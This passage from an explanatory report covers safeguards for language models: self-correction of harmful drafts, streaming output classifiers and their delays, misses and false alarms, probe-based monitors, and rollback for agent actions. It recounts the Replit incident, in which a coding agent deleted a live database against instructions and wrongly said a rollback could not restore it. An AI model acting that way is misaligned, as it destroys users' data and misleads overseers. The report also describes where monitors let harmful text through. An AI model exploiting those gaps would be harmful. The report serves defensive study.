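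Uncertainty is only a rough sign of error. E³RL would keep a wrong step if the model's uncertainty was low, and might erase a correct step if it was high. Redrawing from an unchanged prefix can also fail if the prefix is the problem. If a prefix leads to a bad segment 80% of the time, the first draw and five retries will all be bad 26% of the time. Like the consistency checks for diffusion models, uncertainty would miss fluent harmful text.

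### Harm that the model does not recognise

A model can take back only what it recognises as wrong. Suppose a share $h$ of its first drafts are harmful, it flags a share $r$ of those, and a share $s$ of the replacements are safe. The harmful share that remains is

$$h(1-rs)$$

If the reset version of Llama wrote harmful drafts as often as the ordinary version, the drop from 14.4% to 2.8% would mean that $rs$ was about 81%. Even if every replacement were safe, harmful drafts that the model failed to flag would remain in the output.

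The argument for these methods is that harm is easier to recognise once the model has written some of it. *Any-Depth Alignment* supports this. The model's internal activity looked similar for harmful and harmless conversations directly after the prompt, but the two became easy to tell apart at headers inserted later in the answer. A model may therefore be able to recognise a harmful answer partway through, even if it couldn't predict the harm from the request.

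Some harmful text remains hard for models to detect. The error that leads a model to write something harmful can also keep it from detecting the harm afterwards. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Llama wrote a sexually coercive threat in the voice of a film director and never reset. *Self-ReSET* includes a harder test, in which the inserted reasoning gradually plays down the seriousness of a harmful request. The two models trained to recover from their own mistakes gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time, and no other training method exceeded 10.5%.

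False statements and faulty reasoning may be even harder to take back because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an invented fact may look like any other sentence, while unsafe text often stands out on rereading. All these methods reduce the success rate of deliberate attacks, but a determined attacker can still succeed.

The papers describe experiments, mostly on open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and do not report that any commercial product uses their methods. Outsiders would have trouble detecting it if one did, because a service could hold back its text until the model had finished correcting it, and a user would notice only a pause.

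## Streamed text and completed actions that cannot be recalled

A service can delete text without a trace only if nobody has received it yet. The refusal gate of Howard and colleagues meets this condition because the server discards the gate's greedy probe before showing anything. Chat services usually stream text, sending it to the user while the model is still writing. Once a reader has seen a token or a program has acted on it, erasing it from the model's context changes only what the model writes next. The service can clear the words from the screen, but the reader may have copied or remembered them.

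### Three ways to release text

An operator who runs a safety classifier on a model's output can release text in three ways: show every token at once and stop when the classifier objects, hold back the latest tokens in a buffer, or check the whole answer before showing any of it. Let $B$ be the number of tokens held back, $v$ the generation speed, and $L$ the number of harmful tokens the model writes before the classifier stops it. Then

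$$\text{delay} = \frac{B}{v}, \qquad \text{harmful tokens shown} = \max(0,\, L-B)$$

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and its answer has 600 tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar average, 607 tokens, in a sample of real Claude conversations.

| Design | Wait before the first text | Harmful tokens shown if the stop comes after 40 | Harmful tokens shown if it comes after 100 |
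|---|---|---|---|
| Show at once | none | 40 | 100 |
| 40-token buffer | 0.8 seconds | 0 | 60 |
| Check the whole answer | 12 seconds | 0 | 0 |

Forty tokens are about 30 English words, enough for a short instruction. With the buffer, the reader waits 0.8 seconds once, and then the text arrives at normal speed. The buffer has to be long enough for slow detections, not just average ones, and no design helps if the classifier misses the harm.

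A buffer also allows rollback. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests its streaming classifier in CARE, the system that erases flagged text and retries, and keeps CARE's 40-token buffer. On a public set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Rollbacks made users wait for 70 extra tokens on average, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second. When the model reasoned first, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0% and the extra wait was 101 tokens.

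This is better evidence than the original test of CARE because a separate, larger Qwen model graded the results. That model had also helped label the classifier's training data, but scores from another developer's judge showed a similar improvement, from 64.7% to 95.7% without reasoning.

### How soon classifiers stop harmful answers

Anthropic's streaming classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 10,000 answers to attack prompts, together with a second classifier that checks the prompts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. The researchers then cut each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it and had a language model judge the part a user would have seen. That part was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts. These late stops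 added about a third to the 3.3% of attempts that the system failed to block.

The true share of late stops could be higher. The judge compared the visible text with a full answer from a model that doesn't refuse, so it may have rated a fragment harmless even though it contained one dangerous detail. The software around the classifier can also fail. In an earlier test with human attackers, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

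Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 answers. In almost 86% of the answers, the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence. Even so, a flag near the end of the sentence comes after most of its words. Detection was slower when the text included the model's reasoning, and the classifier then found the unsafe content within 128 tokens only 66.8% of the time.

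*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that stops an answer once it has counted $k$ harmful tokens. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Harmful answers in the paper's data averaged about 416 words, so a typical reader would have seen about 75 words. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped answers that were actually harmful from about 84% to 98%. But it reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%, and a higher $k$ also lets more harmful text through before each stop.

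An early stop can also mean that the classifier is judging the question instead of the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this fault in the first version of their classifier. Almost 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well without reading further. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same prompt, but one was safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs and both answers in 45.8%. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. It would have scored well on a test that measured only how early it stopped harmful answers.

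Lenin and colleagues retrained the classifier on such pairs and then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. In an early round of this work, the retrained version alone caught 72.6% of the answers that turned harmful midway, compared with 47.6% for the average, but it scored lower overall on standard test sets (76.3 compared with 81.0). They released an averaged version, and they advise operators who can't tolerate any leak of the most dangerous material to hold back a short buffer of text.

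### False alarms and computing cost

On six public test sets, the released HaloGuard classifier wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe answers and missed 19.5% of harmful ones. Anthropic's figures look far better. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later system, which added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did.

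The two sets of figures measure different things. The public test sets contain many safe answers about dangerous subjects, where false alarms are most likely, while ordinary conversations rarely touch on such subjects. Anthropic's classifiers also cover a narrower range of harm, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.05% figure counts every refusal, including correct ones.

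The later Anthropic system needs little extra compute because it checks most text with a linear probe on internal activity that the main model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate, slower classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. More than 99% of the traffic that the probe flagged was allowed to continue. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't stop an answer, but it may need several harmful tokens before it reacts.

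According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind also uses probes in Gemini to catch misuse for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar two-stage design, in which two thresholds control how often the second classifier runs and therefore how much compute it uses. The weakness of such designs, according to *Exstill*, is that the stronger classifier never checks what the first one lets through. OpenAI has a slower check that reasons about safety, and sometimes runs it in parallel so that users don't have to wait. If such a check finishes after the text has appeared, the operator can still review the account but can't recall the text.

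Published processing times can also understate the delay. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token when their classifier handles 64 answers at once, but that is each answer's share of a step that takes 23.7 milliseconds. A model that writes 50 tokens per second finishes one every 20 milliseconds, so a classifier that checks tokens one at a time would be about two seconds behind after 600 tokens. The operator would have to slow the text down, check several tokens per step or use a longer buffer.

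### When a random draw becomes an action

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that other software reads and carries out. Until the software runs the call, the system can discard it like any other text. If the call has already deleted a file, erasing the call from the context removes the agent's record of the deletion but doesn't restore the file.

Random sampling therefore carries more risk in a tool call than in a conversation. Suppose an agent is tidying a folder, and the token that determines its action has a 99.9% chance of being "archive" and a 0.1% chance of being "delete". Over 1,000 runs, there is a 63% chance that the agent deletes the folder at least once. In a conversation, the model could correct the wrong word in its next sentence.

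The system can reduce this risk by drawing the call twice from the same context and running a deletion only if both draws produce it. The chance of an accidental deletion then falls to one in a million. This protects only against an unlucky draw. If the agent has misread its instructions and gives "delete" a probability of 95%, both draws will usually be deletions. A separate check just before the action can help in that case, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using their inserted assistant header at that point.

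### Making actions reversible

In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Renaming a file is reversible. Deleting the only copy is not, but it becomes reversible if the system saves another copy first. Engineers used such precautions long before language models:

| Remedy | What the software does | What can still go wrong |
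|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Lists what a command would change without running it | The data may change before the real run |
| Confirmation | Waits for a person to approve the call | The person may approve it without reading it |
| Sandbox | Lets the agent work on an isolated copy | Someone may copy a bad result to the live system |
| Snapshot | Saves the state so that an operator can restore it | Restoring it also discards good work done since |
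| Transaction | Applies a group of changes together or not at all | It can't cover an email that has already gone out |
| Compensating step | Offsets an action with another, such as a refund | The second action may fail or cost money |

Compensating steps suit long tasks that involve several organisations. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a visa appointment, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, which plans these cancellations when it sets up the task and runs them in reverse order after a failure. A language model writes the cancellation steps, so they can be wrong. If each step independently works 99% of the time, a task with five of them has about a 5% chance of an incomplete reversal. Another system, STRATUS, divides the work into short transactions and keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate agent can undo them.

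Restoring only the files can confuse an agent, because its context still describes changes that no longer exist. If the system rewinds only the context, the agent may repeat a step it has already carried out. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the environment to the same checkpoint. It also keeps a memory of the failed attempt, because without new information the agent would be just as likely to fail again.

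In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent has a tool for requesting a return to an earlier state. Its instructions suggest using the tool when its actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption it now believes is wrong. The agent has to give a reason, and it returns with a lesson about what went wrong. The request can't change the environment directly, so a mistaken one does limited damage. The paper compares these agents with others that run on the same prompt without the tool. As with models trained to withdraw harmful text, the method depends on the agent noticing its mistake.

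An incident at the software company Replit shows why operators should keep the means of recovery outside the agent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. One incident can't show whether the deletion was a rare result of random sampling or what the agent would usually have done. To find out, engineers would have to restart the agent many times from the same saved state in a sandbox and count the deletions.

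Snapshots work only for systems that the operator controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, distinguishes between restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. It calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds that the ability to undo outside effects is even rarer. Most of these systems don't record which decisions followed from which stored information, so an operator who later discovers that an attacker planted a false record has no list of actions to repair.

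Delaying a payment or an email can serve the same purpose as buffering text. If a mail server holds each message for a minute, a person or a classifier can cancel it during that time.
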